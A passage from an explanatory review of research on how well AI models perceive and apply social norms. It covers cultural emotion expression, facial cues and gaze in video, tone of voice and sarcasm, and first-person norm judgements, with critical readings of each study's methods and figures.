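A shortage of text is an even less convincing explanation for the results of *Expressing Social Emotions* (Bhattacharyya, Mehta and colleagues, 2026). The paper compared six models with an earlier survey in which 598 European Americans and Latin Americans rated how strongly they would express various emotions in everyday situations. Latin Americans gave higher ratings to emotions that bring people closer, such as friendly feelings and guilt, while European Americans gave higher ratings to emotions that assert the individual, such as pride and anger.

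When the models answered as members of each culture, all six made both groups favour the emotions that bring people closer. They were wrong about European Americans, whose culture is much better represented in their training data. The researchers suggest that developers train assistants to be warm and agreeable, which could affect how they portray other people. (One table in the paper classifies anger as bringing people closer and guilt as asserting the individual, the opposite of its text. This looks like a slip, but if the analysis used those labels, the results for negative emotions would be unreliable.)

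The models' answers also varied too little. Judging by the spread of ratings for European Americans, the human participants effectively used 4.9 points of the six-point scale, while the models used 2.8. A model can estimate the average well and still give the false impression that nearly everyone agrees.

Prompting models in the local language helped with taarof but not here. The prompts about Mexicans and Chileans were originally in Spanish, and switching to English brought all six models closer to the human results. Perhaps much of what models learned about Latin Americans came from English writing about them. Several of the models were small, including GPT-4o mini and Mistral 7B, so the leading models of 2026 might do better.

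In *Strangers in a new culture see only what they know*, Weng, Alzughbi and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o whether short exchanges between people from different countries contained a violation of cultural norms. It detected only 36% of the violations, and wrongly reported a violation in one of the 256 exchanges that had none. It caught 67% of violations involving attitudes to authority but under 5% of those involving tolerance of uncertainty.

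The 36% figure is much weaker evidence than it seems, because it comes from only four different violations. The researchers wrote eight exchanges and produced 512 versions by changing the speakers' ages, genders and nationalities. In one of the four violations, a person is nervous about pitching an unfinished idea, and a colleague replies that it's early days and they shouldn't worry so much. The researchers counted this as a violation because the two speakers' countries differ in their average tolerance of uncertainty, but many people from either country might consider the reply normal.

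### How large the training gap is

Models trained mostly on text have a good knowledge of norms that can be stated in a short phrase and that most people in a well-documented society share. These norms make up a large part of everyday etiquette, including many rules that people rarely say aloud.

Some failures in these studies came from models not using information they already had, rather than from something missing in the text. Changing the language of the prompt removed much of the difficulty with taarof, and a one-sentence hint helped two models similarly in the group chats. Training on more video of Iranian taxi rides might also improve their scores, but changing the prompt is easier.

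The models were clearly less accurate about how often people let a breach of a norm pass and how much societies differ. Ordinary writing gives a biased picture of how often breaches are let pass, and it covers differences between societies unevenly. Text could still teach models about both, because the surveys that revealed these errors could be used as training data. The private habits of a particular group are a more lasting gap, since a model has to learn them from the group itself, for example by reading its members' messages or watching them eat.

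Text is most likely to miss norms that nobody can put into words, but these studies barely tested such norms. The Farsi pattern is the closest example, and the evidence for it concerns a single old model. The studies can't show whether text teaches norms such as how long to look at a stranger or how close to stand, because they described every situation in words before the model judged it.

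## What models make of faces and gestures

When a model receives a scene as video, no one has picked out the reaction that matters, such as a frown. The model has to detect the frown, work out who is frowning at whom, and decide whether it means anything. A model that misreads the frown needs better training, but if the frown was never in its input, the input has to improve.

### A two-second frown on its way into a model

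Suppose a camera films the dinner, and the host frowns at the guest's phone for two seconds. Most systems don't give the model the whole recording. They take still frames from it, often about one a second, so the model receives two pictures of the frown. Shorter expressions can fall between frames. If frames are *T* seconds apart and an expression lasts *d* seconds, the chance that at least one frame shows it is

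min(1, *d*/*T*).

A system that samples one frame a second has a one in two chance of catching a half-second glance and a one in four chance of catching a quarter-second wince. Some systems take a fixed number of frames however long the video is. If they spread 32 frames over five minutes, the frames are more than nine seconds apart, and the chance of catching a two-second frown is about one in five.

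Sampling also loses timing. If the guest takes out the phone and the host frowns within the same second, the next frame shows both, and the model can't tell from the pictures which came first. A single frame can mislead by catching someone mid-blink or mid-word.

The system then cuts each frame into small square patches and turns them into tokens, which the model processes along with the user's question. A frame 448 pixels wide and high, cut into patches 14 pixels across, gives 1,024 patches. If the host's face takes up a tenth of the frame's width, it covers about ten of them. Many models merge neighbouring patches in groups of four, which would leave two or three tokens for the whole face. At this size, the host's eyebrows move only a pixel or two when lowered, and so do the eyes when the host looks from the phone to the person holding it. A close-up would preserve far more of this detail.

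Developers could supply more frames, but the number of tokens rises quickly. At 256 tokens a frame, a video of a two-hour dinner takes about 1.8 million tokens at one frame a second and 44 million at 24 frames a second, the rate used in cinema.

### Video turned into captions

Many systems remove the face from the data before the language model receives it. *The Social Gaze of LLMs* (Liu, Rabbani and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 176 papers on systems that use language models to interpret human behaviour. In 109 of them, the system started from video. But of the 176, the language model received only text, such as transcripts and captions, in 77 papers, and text and still images in another 72. It received moving video or sound in at most 27.

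A caption can preserve the frown, as the guest's message to a friend did, but only if the captioning software includes it. The caption "Six people are eating dinner" is accurate but leaves out everything the other guests learned. Liu and colleagues warn that converting video to text may lose changes in gaze, conversational timing and emotion in the voice, though they did not measure how much any system lost. Their search ended in August 2025, and more models now accept video directly, so the proportion may have fallen.

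### Missed cues and invented meanings

In *Mind the Motions*, Lee, Jeong and colleagues (2025) tested separately whether models detect a cue and whether they can interpret it. They collected four-second clips from films, sitcoms and reality shows, covering 222 kinds of nonverbal cue and 397 states of mind. They took the possible meanings from a body language dictionary by Joe Navarro, a former FBI agent. Annotators chose the meaning that best fitted the scene, or marked the cue as "invalid" if it was easy to notice but didn't indicate any state of mind.

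Without video, the leading models matched cues to the dictionary's meanings better than psychologists did. They were much worse at detecting whether a named cue appeared in a clip. GPT-4o was right 45% of the time, compared with about 90% for people.

The scoring makes this apparently serious failure of detection hard to interpret. A small model, InternVL3-2B, scored 95.6%, probably because it nearly always answered that the cue appeared. Answering that way earns a high score only if nearly all the cues did appear, so GPT-4o's low score may partly reflect caution. When models had to choose the right cue from four options, GPT-4o scored 64.3%, compared with 25% for guessing. The paper gives no human score for this version.

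To test interpretation, the researchers told the model which cue to explain and gave it up to a minute of dialogue.

| | Correct when the cue had a meaning | Correct when it had none |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 76.3% | 86.3% |
| Non-experts | 63.3% | 73.3% |
| GPT-o1 | 64.9% | 50.6% |
| GPT-4o | 64.9% | 49.4% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 65.5% | 30.0% |

The models explained meaningful cues about as well as the non-experts. They fell behind because they also read meaning into cues that had none. GPT-o1, for example, interpreted someone who was just sitting forward as trying to show empathy.

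This error would cause more trouble in daily life than in the test, where roughly one cue in six was meaningless. Suppose, to use an invented figure, that 80 of every 100 noticeable movements at a real dinner mean nothing. At GPT-4o's rates, a model would assign a meaning to about 40 of those 80 and correctly explain 13 of the other 20. At least three-quarters of the meanings it reported would be wrong. A model that learned norms this way would conclude that people disapproved of things nobody minded.

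The dictionary is a questionable standard, because Patterson and colleagues reject the idea that body language can be decoded this way. That objection applies less to the over-interpretation, since the models' error was reading too much into a movement. The scores also come from 2024 models, GPT-4o and GPT-o1, and newer ones may be more restrained.

The paper also says that models did worse than people on every task, but GPT-o1 chose the next line of dialogue correctly 95.7% of the time, compared with 90% for experts. The preceding dialogue may have been enough to identify many of these lines.

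### Mime

*MimeQA* (Li, Tjandrasuwita and colleagues, 2025) tested models on performances without dialogue, using 806 questions about 101 mime videos. The questions ranged from what object a performer was pretending to hold to whether the characters' behaviour was appropriate. People answered 86% correctly, and most models scored between about 20% and 30%. The newest model tested, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 38.3%. That model came out in 2025, so these scores are also old.

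Models had the most difficulty identifying imaginary objects and activities. Gemini 2.5 Pro got 28.4% of these questions right, while people got 89.8%. The gap was smaller for recognising emotions (43.7% against 83.9%) and for social judgement, the category that includes norms (51.7% against 80.5%).

To find out how much the models used the video, the researchers repeated the test with only the written questions. Gemini 2.5 Pro's overall score fell to 15.5%, so it had clearly used information from the performances. InternVL2.5, an open model, scored 20.6% without video and 21.6% with it. On social judgement, it scored higher without the video (43.7%) than with it (33.3%).

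A model given the video can also answer from general knowledge about the world instead of from what the video shows. In one performance, surgeons use their phones during an operation and leave one inside the patient, who dies. Gemini 1.5 Pro's answer described the surgeons as behaving professionally. Li and colleagues attribute this to assumptions from its language training. Surgeons usually do behave professionally, so a model that relies on what is usual will miss the cases where they don't.

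Other wrong answers about behaviour began with a failure to identify what someone was doing. Gemini 1.5 Pro misidentified a man raising his hands as holding a trapeze, and wrongly described what happened next. When the researchers told it that he had lifted two imaginary children onto his shoulders, it correctly answered that he then juggled them. This is only one example, but it shows how to distinguish a failure to recognise a cue from a failure to interpret it. If describing the cue in words fixes the answer, the model could already interpret it.

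The researchers also tried giving a model automatic descriptions of the performers' movements. The software could recognise only 60 actions, and it sometimes misled the model by labelling a quarrel as nausea or vomiting, which shows that a wrong description can be worse than none. Accuracy on imaginary objects and activities rose from 2.3% to 7.0%, while accuracy on characters' beliefs and motives fell from 52.2% to 34.8%. Neither change is strong evidence, because each appears to reflect only a few answers, with correct answers rising from one to three out of 43 and falling from 12 to eight out of 23.

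Mime is an unusual test of social perception because the performers exaggerate and the objects are invisible. A model that can't recognise a mimed trapeze may still recognise a real frown.

### Who is looking at whom

Newer models still have difficulty with gaze. *GRASP* (Kim, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested three of them on about 1,000 questions about videos of groups, such as who a person was looking at or who had pointed at something.

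| Model | Gaze | Gesture | Gaze and gesture together | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 41.8% | 67.6% | 44.3% | 50.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 34.9% | 60.4% | 39.0% | 43.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 30.2% | 46.5% | 37.3% | 37.0% |

All three did better on gestures than on gaze. One likely reason is size, since an arm stretched across a table covers many more image patches than a pair of eyes. Questions about gaze can also require the model to follow a line from one person's eyes to someone else across the room. For norms, knowing where someone is looking can matter more than recognising their expression, because a frown at the guest's phone and a frown at the soup may look identical.

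The scores are uncertain because software produced most of the labels. One program estimated where people were looking, while Gemini identified the gestures and generated the questions. Human reviewers checked only a sample. Errors in the labels would tend to lower every model's score, and Gemini may have had an advantage because a related model wrote the questions. The main results include no human score, so they can't show how far the models are from human performance.

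Kim and colleagues also trained models with a reward for mentioning the right participants in their reasoning. This raised the gaze score of Qwen3.5-9B, a fairly small open model, from 32.8% to 48.0%. The trained model received only two frames a second, so video at that rate can contain more information about gaze than the original model used. However, some of the gain may come from learning patterns specific to the labelling software. The same model improved by less than two points on three other tests of social video.

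(Part of the footage came from SocialGesture, an earlier dataset of people gesturing in groups.)

### Relationships

What a gesture means often depends on the relationship between the people involved. A shove can be friendly between brothers but alarming between strangers. In *PIVOTS-Bench*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2026) had models rate relationships in short videos on six five-point scales, such as how equal and how cooperative the two people were. On the larger of two sets of videos, GPT-5 matched the reference rating 56.9% of the time and Gemini 2.5 Pro 47.7%, compared with 20% for guessing. Both models date from 2025. GPT-5's score is probably too high, because it drafted the reference ratings and the researchers changed only about a quarter of them.

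The same study measured how much video helped an open model, Qwen3-VL-32B. On that set, the model scored 31.4% with the dialogue alone, 33.7% with the video alone and 34.5% with both. The gain may have been small because the dialogue already contained most of the useful information, but the model was also poor at using visual cues. When it had to choose which two of five visual cues best supported a rating, it scored 33.5%, below the 40% expected from guessing.

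*FriendBench* (Girard, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that models can do as well as people. It used 20-second clips of 96 pairs of people discussing a question such as whether they would rather fly or be invisible. Half the pairs already knew each other and half had just met. All the pairs were playing the same game, so the topic was little help in telling the two groups apart. HumanSense, another 2026 benchmark, has a similar task, but Girard and colleagues point out that their labels record whether people had met before, rather than how close they seem to a viewer.

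About 90 people judged clips in each format, with each person judging around 32. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| | Transcript | Sound | Sound and picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average person | 49.9% | 56.3% | 60.9% |
| Majority vote of the people | 51.0% | 63.5% | 71.9% |
| Best model | 56.2% | 66.7% | 66.7% |

With only the transcript, neither people nor models did reliably better than guessing. With sound and picture, the best model beat the average person, and its score was not statistically different from that of the majority vote.

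That doesn't mean models in general match people. The 26 "models" in the study include the same systems tested with different inputs and settings. Only five of these entries received video, and they came from three systems, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Meta's Muse Spark 1.1. Only Gemini 3.5 Flash did reliably better than chance on video, and only with its extended reasoning switched off. With so few clips, the 95% confidence interval for its score runs from 57% to 75%, so the study could easily have failed to detect a moderate difference from the majority vote.

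People scored about 4.5 points higher when they could see the speakers as well as hear them. Gemini 3.5 Flash improved by about three points, but Gemini 3.1 Pro dropped by nine and Muse Spark by three. The best model score was 66.7% in both formats, though a different model came first in each.

The best video model also reached its score in a different way from people. It correctly identified 91.7% of the strangers but only 41.7% of the pairs who knew each other, while the majority vote identified 74.5% and 70.2%. To separate this leaning from the ability to tell the groups apart, the researchers calculated

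*d′* = *z*(familiar pairs called familiar) − *z*(strangers called familiar),

where *z* converts a proportion into a position on a normal curve. A *d′* of zero means that someone can't tell the groups apart at all. The best model scored 1.12 and the majority vote 1.16, which is almost the same.

The model therefore distinguished the groups about as well as the crowd did, but needed more evidence before answering that two people knew each other. Under the method's usual assumptions, a *d′* of 1.12 would give about 71% accuracy without the bias towards "stranger", close to the crowd's 72%. Adjusting the model's threshold might therefore be enough to bring its accuracy close to the crowd's, without any improvement in its perception. Girard and colleagues considered whether the models had learned that most pairs of people are strangers, but the direction and size of the bias varied too much between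 models for that explanation to be convincing. They used only one prompt, and different wording might change the bias.

If this tendency carries over to other settings, a model watching old friends at dinner could mistake them for strangers and their teasing for rudeness.

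## What models make of tone of voice

A dinner guest asks whether anyone minds if they take a call at the table, and the host replies, "Fine, do what you want." In a warm tone this gives permission, but in a cold one it is a rebuke, and a guest who takes the call has misread it. A voice assistant can distinguish the two only if the tone reaches the model along with the words.

Even then, the assistant needs two abilities beyond detecting the coldness. If the host is talking to it, it has to answer suitably. To learn anything about norms, it has to infer that the host disapproves of calls at the table and isn't just tired.

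### From speech to reply

In the older design for voice assistants, one model transcribes the speech, a language model writes a reply to the transcript, and a third model reads the reply aloud. The original ChatGPT Voice worked this way, according to HotHardware's *OpenAI's GPT-Live Lets ChatGPT Listen And Talk At The Same Time*, and lost information at the hand-offs. The host's remark becomes the text "Fine, do what you want" whether it was warm or cold. The language model then has the same input in both cases, so

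p(reply | warm remark) = p(reply | cold remark).

A better language model can't fix the loss of tone in a transcript. A developer could add a label such as "(coldly)" to the transcript, but would need another model to identify the tone.

In the newer design, an encoder turns short slices of the recording into audio tokens, which the language model processes directly. Many such models also produce their reply as audio tokens, which a decoder converts into sound. If the cold "fine" is shorter and flatter than the warm one, the encoder can turn them into different tokens, and the model can respond differently.

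That difference can still get lost. Training an encoder for transcription does little to make it preserve anything that doesn't help identify the words. Most audio models also began as text models, and developers added sound later, so the models may still rely on words even when the tone is available.

### Whether models use the sound

Yadavalli, Pimentel and colleagues (2025), in *What Do Prosody and Text Convey?*, estimated that in speech from television and podcasts, audio carries over ten times as much information about sarcasm and emotion as the text alone. But *On the Contribution of Lexical Features to Speech Emotion Recognition* (2025) found that systems using only the words sometimes matched or beat systems using acoustic features. This may be because the acoustic systems used the sound poorly, or because people often name their feelings.

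Chen, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Audio LLMs Really LISTEN, or Just Transcribe?*, separated the emotional cues in a speaker's words from those in the voice. They asked models to identify the speaker's emotion in short clips. In some clips, actors read neutral sentences such as "It's eleven o'clock" in different emotional tones. In others, the words and voice agreed, the words and voice conflicted (as in sarcasm), or there were only sounds such as laughs and sighs, with no words. The table shows the percentage of correct answers and the score from always giving the most common answer.

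| Clip | Input | Most common answer | Qwen2.5-Omni | Qwen3-Omni | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral words | Sound | 16.9% | 34.0% | 29.3% | 34.9% |
| Neutral words | Sound and transcript | 16.9% | 19.8% | 25.3% | 41.7% |
| Words and voice agree | Sound | 26.5% | 36.6% | 42.4% | 37.6% |
| Words and voice conflict | Sound | 39.0% | 38.5% | 37.4% | 36.9% |
| No words | Sound | 32.6% | 22.7% | 21.0% | 15.7% |

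The first row shows that these models do more than transcribe, since the words in the neutral sentences don't indicate the emotion. But the models use the voice badly. All three did worse on sighs and laughs than the program that always gives the same answer. Adding a transcript to the neutral sentences also cut Qwen2.5-Omni's accuracy by 14 points, although the transcript contained only words already in the recording. The same addition raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy by seven points, however.

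The study reports no human scores, and people may find it hard to agree on the emotion labels. Even when the words and voice matched, no model got more than about 43% right.

### Hearing sarcasm, and imagining it

*CLASH* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested how much models rely on words by altering recordings. One version kept the words but flattened the pitch and loudness. Another kept the melody of the speech but made the words hard to understand. The paper measured how well Qwen3-Omni detected sarcasm by the probability that it scored a sarcastic clip higher than a sincere one, where 0.5 is guessing.

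On English clips, the model scored 0.775 with the original sound, 0.669 with the flattened version and 0.370 with the melody alone. On Mandarin clips, the scores were 0.734, 0.688 and 0.549. The English melody score fell below 0.5 partly because the sarcastic clips were longer and the model gave long unintelligible clips low sarcasm scores. After the researchers adjusted for length, the flattened version still scored higher than the melody alone, by 0.135 in English and 0.148 in Mandarin.

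So this model relied mainly on words, although flattening the delivery of the English clips lowered its score by about a tenth of a point. It is reasonable to rely on words to some extent, because a sarcastic tone often makes sense only when the listener knows what the speaker said.

Models can also make too much of the tone. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Hear What They Expect*, gave Qwen3-Omni English sitcom dialogue and Mandarin stand-up comedy, with and without sound. Adding sound to the transcript produced new false alarms in 9.8% of the English clips, while missed sarcasm fell by 7.5%. In Mandarin, the figures were 8.6% and 9.7%. (The paper's abstract claims that sound didn't improve the detection of real sarcasm, but a fall in missed sarcasm is exactly such an improvement.)

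About half of these clips were sarcastic, a far higher share than in most conversations. The English figures mean that adding sound led the model to misjudge roughly another 20% of sincere remarks and catch another 15% of sarcastic ones. If only one remark in 20 were sarcastic, adding sound would produce about 190 more false alarms per 1,000 remarks, but only seven or eight more correct detections.

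In their false alarms, the models associated sarcasm with high pitch and irregular pauses, although the sarcastic speakers in the English clips tended to lower their pitch. When the researchers changed only the pitch and pauses of sincere clips, the false alarm rate rose to as much as 60%. The same changes misled Gemini 3 Flash Preview, a newer model from a different developer. Such a model could therefore misclassify a host's kindly meant "fine" as sarcastic if she has a high voice and hesitates before the word.

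These findings are compatible, because a model can depend mostly on words and still apply a crude stereotype to the voice when the words are ambiguous. Newer models may make better use of sound. In the FriendBench study, the best model told friends from strangers more accurately from audio than from a transcript.

### Same words, different delivery

Researchers can test whether a model's replies take account of tone by giving it the same sentence spoken in two tones that call for different replies. Each reply must suit the tone it answers. A model that ignores tone can't do well on both, however well it guesses from the words.

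Yang, Tu and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark on this principle in *ParaS2S*. A language model wrote sentences and paired each with two contrasting deliveries, such as "The city is planning to build a new mall near my house", said happily or angrily. Automatic checks rejected a sentence if its words revealed the delivery, if either delivery was implausible, or if both called for the same reply. Speech software then produced the recordings, and three people removed those with the wrong words or delivery.

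This yielded 1,200 pairs, divided equally between emotion, sarcasm, age and gender. The age and gender pairs test whether a model recognises who is speaking, not the speaker's tone. The researchers also added 1,490 recordings of human speech from two existing collections, which do not come in contrasting pairs.

The models replied in speech. Software transcribed each reply and described its tone. A language model then rated from 1 to 5 how well the reply suited the original remark and its delivery. Thanking someone for a sarcastic compliment scores 1, while recognising the dissatisfaction and responding well can score 5. A model that gives the same reply to both deliveries of a remark often gets 5 for one and 1 for the other, which averages 3.

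| System | Contrasting pairs | Human speech | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcription, without the tone | 3.02 | 3.49 | 3.18 |
| GPT-4o audio | 3.28 | 3.64 | 3.40 |
| Gemini | 3.45 | 3.76 | 3.55 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 3.25 | 3.61 | 3.37 |
| Kimi-Audio | 2.89 | 1.27 | 2.35 |
| Kimi-Audio after demonstrations | 4.08 | 3.71 | 3.96 |
| Kimi-Audio after reinforcement learning | 4.44 | 4.16 | 4.38 |
| Correct words and tone supplied as text | 4.71 | 4.77 | 4.73 |

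The most informative comparison is between the first and last rows. Both systems use a language model to write the reply and the same software to speak it. When the researchers supplied the correct label for the speaker's delivery, the score rose from 3.18 to 4.73. The language model could answer suitably when it had a description of the tone, so the main problem was getting that information to it.

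Without special training, the audio models did little better than transcription. On sarcasm, GPT-4o scored 2.96 and Qwen2.5-Omni 2.94, compared with 3.01 for the system that received no information about tone. They seemed to do better on emotion, but the scores depended on the rater. In a separate sample, the automatic judge gave three audio models between 3.49 and 3.71 on emotion, while trained human raters gave them between 2.38 and 2.71. In another test, ten untrained listeners gave higher scores.

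Yang and colleagues also tried using an audio model as the judge. Its ratings matched human ones less well than their own method did with correct labels (a correlation of 0.62, against 0.78), because it often inferred the tone from the words, as the models it was judging did.

### Rewarding replies that fit the tone

Yang and colleagues then used the judge to train Kimi-Audio, an open model. They began with spoken demonstrations of suitable replies, because the original model produced so few good ones that there was little to reward. Next, they had the resulting model give 32 replies to each of up to 10,000 remarks, scored the replies with the judge, and trained a second, faster model to predict the scores and serve as the reward model.

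In the final stage, Kimi-Audio gave eight replies to each remark. The reward model scored them, and the training algorithm compared each reply with the rest of its group:

advantage = (score − group average) / group standard deviation.

Suppose the host says "Fine, do what you want" coldly, and the eight replies score 5, 4, 2, 1, 1, 1, 1 and 1. The average is 2 and the standard deviation is 1.5, so the best reply has an advantage of 2 and the worst ones −0.67. Training makes the best reply more likely and the worst ones less likely. A penalty for moving too far from the earlier model helps the model keep its other abilities. If all eight replies score the same, the model learns nothing from the remark.

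Demonstrations raised the overall score from 2.35 to 3.96, and reinforcement learning raised it to 4.38, a gain of about 11%. Untrained listeners rated a smaller sample 2.70, 4.00 and 4.30 at the same three stages. Most of the improvement came from the demonstrations, but reinforcement learning reduced the amount needed. With 20 hours of demonstrations, it produced a better model than 100 hours of demonstrations alone, though it didn't help with only five hours.

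The gain is probably smaller outside the benchmark, because the training remarks were produced the same way as the contrasting pairs and the judge that shaped the reward also gave the final scores. On human speech, which is a better guide, the trained model scored 4.16 and Gemini 3.76. That lead is more modest than the comparison with Kimi-Audio's very low starting score suggests.

The reward also trains the model to follow the social norms in the scoring guide. Under the guide, suggesting masculine perfume to a woman counts as awkward, and one example calls for different gym clothes depending on whether the voice is male or female. Some users would welcome this and others would object.

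### Missed sarcasm in longer situations

*SpeechParaling-Bench* (Liu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) covers more than 100 vocal features, from whispering to a contemptuous tone, in 1,001 spoken requests with English and Chinese versions. Two of its three tasks test how well a model controls its own voice, by having it read a sentence in a given style or change style partway through. Only the third, "situational adaptation", tests whether the model responds suitably to the user's voice.

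Gemini 3 Pro judged each reply against one from a fixed comparison model. In English, GPT Audio scored 57.7 out of 100 on situational adaptation and Gemini Audio scored 52.4. In Chinese, ByteDance's Doubao led with 58.2, while Gemini Audio scored 23.0. These scores come from wins and ties in those comparisons, so they don't measure how often a reply was suitable.

The researchers also examined Gemini Audio's failures in Chinese by hand. It failed on 67 of 190 samples, and they attributed 29 of those failures (43.3%) to neglecting the user's tone, which is about 15% of all the samples. The true figure may be higher, because they put some replies that ignored laughter or an affectionate tone into other categories.

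In one of the 29, a user says sarcastically, "Look at what you've done, truly 'perfect' isn't it?" and the model replies that it is glad the user thinks so. The words alone were reason to suspect sarcasm, since people rarely begin sincere praise with "look at what you've done".

### What developers claim in 2026

OpenAI's main claims for its latest voice assistant are about timing. *Introducing GPT-Live* (2026) presents a model for ChatGPT Voice that can listen and speak at the same time, and can say "mhmm" to show attention while the user is still talking. This restores some of the mid-sentence feedback that typed chat lacks. But "mhmm" is a generic response. To gasp at the right moment, the model would have to follow what the speaker is saying and how they feel about it.

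OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-Live-1 in the API* lists tone among the model's strengths, but this refers to the assistant's own voice, which developers can adjust. Torres (2026) reports in *OpenAI Launches GPT-Live Voice That Talks Like a Person* that GPT-Live can pick up emotional cues and respond differently to a frustrated question than to a curious one. The OpenAI test results that HotHardware reports cover science questions, web searches and telecom support calls, which would not show whether it can do this.

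The independent tests described above don't include GPT-Live. Most of the models in them date from 2024 or 2025, so GPT-Live may well do better. However, it can hand difficult questions to a text model in the background. Unless the voice model also describes the user's tone, the text model will have no more to go on than a transcript.

### Inferring a broken norm

None of these studies tests whether a model can infer from someone's tone that a norm was broken. Sarcastic praise of an assistant comes closest, because it expresses disapproval of the assistant's own behaviour. But in ParaS2S, a model can get full marks by apologising and asking what was wrong, without working out which expectation it failed to meet.

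Errors in detecting tone would also weaken any such inference. In the earlier example of the lunch abroad, an angry reaction raised the visitor's belief that there was a rule from 50% to 86%. Suppose cold remarks are equally informative, with a 60% chance of a cold reply if the guest broke a rule and 10% if not. If a model correctly identifies cold and warm remarks 70% of the time, its belief after detecting coldness should be

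(0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.3) / [(0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.3) + (0.1 × 0.7 + 0.9 × 0.3)] ≈ 0.61.

A model that treated its own reading of the tone as reliable would be far too confident that the guest had done something wrong.

A test that varies the tone but keeps the words the same could measure this ability directly. The model would hear a guest ask to take a call and the host answer "Fine, do what you want", warmly in one version and coldly in the other. It would then advise a second guest, whose phone is ringing, on whether to answer it. In a third version, the host could mention a bad headache before the cold reply, to check whether the model still attributes the coldness to the call.

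## Whether seeing the scene improves judgements of what is appropriate

Detecting a frown helps a model follow norms only if it improves the model's judgement of what to do. Showing the model a picture of the scene could improve that judgement by narrowing the input gap. Training the model on pictures narrows the training gap and might help even when the user only types. Most of the evidence below is about showing the model the scene.

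### What to do next in a first-person video

*EGONORMIA* (Rezaei, Fu and colleagues, 2025) asked models what a person wearing a camera should do next. In one clip, the wearer's hiking partner has a boot stuck in mud. The wearer could step in and help, keep a distance and offer encouragement, find another route, or go to dry ground and act as an anchor while the partner pulls free. Going to dry ground is the best answer, because the wearer can help from there without getting stuck too. The other options are plausible, since each follows from a norm such as politeness or safety.

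The test has 1,853 multiple-choice questions about 1,077 clips from Ego4D, a large collection of everyday footage from wearable cameras. It covers seven kinds of norm: safety, privacy, personal space, politeness, cooperation, coordination, and communication (making one's intentions clear to others). The model chooses an action and then a justification, and gets credit only if both are right.

Models answered the questions alone, with a written description of the scene, or with the video. In the video condition, they saw frames taken once a second and arranged in a grid as a single image, with no sound. The table shows the percentage of questions answered correctly.

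| Model | Questions only | With a description | With video frames |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 17.7% | 21.0% | 39.8% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 12.2% | 14.7% | 41.7% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 21.2% | 30.7% | 45.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 22.1% | not reported | 53.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | not reported | 23.9% | 36.0% |
| InternVL 2.5 | 15.3% | 32.7% | 15.1% |
| o3-mini | 15.0% | 41.5% | not reported |
| DeepSeek R1 | 16.1% | 36.5% | not reported |

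People scored 92.4%. (These figures come from the preprint, where Gemini 2.5 Flash did best. In the published version, Rezaei and colleagues name Gemini 2.5 Pro as the best model, with 53.9%.)

The comparisons within a model are the most useful. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro both judged the situations much better when they could see them. Adding a description raised GPT-4o's score by 3 points, while adding the frames raised it by 22. For Gemini 1.5 Pro, the gains were about 10 and 24 points.

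The human score makes the right answers look clearer than they are. A question stayed in the test only if two annotators agreed on the best action, which removed many of the situations that people would argue about. All 90 annotators were also in the United States, while the Ego4D footage comes from 74 locations (Zamani and Ziaeetabar, 2026, *Vision-Language Models for Egocentric Video*), so a model could lose points for choosing an action that follows the local custom.

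### Whether words could have carried the same information

The experiment compared the frames with only one kind of description, so the lower scores with descriptions don't prove Rezaei and colleagues' conclusion that there is "a fundamental limitation of language" in conveying things like spatial relationships and visible emotion. Gemini 1.5 Flash, a small model from 2024, wrote all the descriptions. It scored only 14.7% with its own descriptions, compared with 41.7% with the frames. In one of the paper's examples, o3-mini received only the description of a clip at a scenic viewpoint and advised the wearer to hold on to a railing that wasn't there. A careful human observer might have described the scene better.

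The way the researchers made the questions also suggests that text can convey much of what is needed to judge a scene. A model described each clip in writing. A language model then used this description to write the most appropriate action, along with alternatives for altered versions of the scene. Human annotators checked the answers against the video and replaced some of them. So for every question that kept its original answer, a language model had produced that answer from a written description alone.

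The choice of questions favoured video too. The researchers removed questions that models could easily answer without seeing anything, which makes sense if the aim is to test vision. But this pushed every questions-only score below the 25.3% a program would get by always choosing the same option. It also means the results don't measure how often seeing the scene matters in ordinary life. As a hypothetical example, if the filter removed half of the original questions and video would have added nothing on those, GPT-4o's gain from video over the questions alone would have been 11 points across the full set instead of 22.

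Some of the results instead favour descriptions over frames. InternVL 2.5 gained nothing from the frames but more than doubled its score with descriptions. Working from descriptions alone, o3-mini did slightly better than GPT-4o with the frames. These are different models, and o3-mini reasons at length before it answers, so the comparison can't establish that descriptions are as good as pictures, but it does show that a stronger reasoner can get far more out of the same imperfect text.

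The format of the pictures mattered nearly as much as having them. Gemini 1.5 Pro's combined score was 45.3% with the grid of frames but only 32.3% with the video in its native format, barely more than the 30.7% it scored with descriptions. The grid may have suited this model in particular. On choosing the action alone, though, the native video had a clear lead over the description, 48.9% to 37.3%.

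The researchers also shuffled the frames, which lowered Gemini 1.5 Pro's score from 45.3% to 31.9% when the frames were in a grid but raised it from 30.5% to 35.4% when they were separate images. It is therefore unclear how much the model used the order of events, which helps to show what someone was reacting to.

These results support the narrower conclusion that several multimodal models get more from frames than from a short automatic description of them. We don't know how much a good description would have closed the gap.

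### Misreading the scene or misjudging the norm

To find out why models failed, Rezaei and colleagues read the reasoning that GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote for 100 of the questions. They attribute over 70% of the errors to normative reasoning, such as choosing an action that isn't sensible or prioritizing the wrong norm, and under 25% to perception. If that is right, fixing the perception errors would correct at most a quarter of Gemini 2.5 Flash's mistakes, raising its score from 53.7% to about 65%, still far below the human score.

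But the two kinds of error are hard to separate in this test, because each wrong option is usually right in a slightly different situation. The instructions for generating options use the example of someone walking a dog beside a road, where the right action is to keep the dog on a leash. The alternatives would suit a trainer who has found a stray, the owner of a tiny dog at the edge of a muddy field, and a blind person with a guide dog. A model that chooses to let the dog lead the way may know all four norms but have mistaken a pet for a guide dog.

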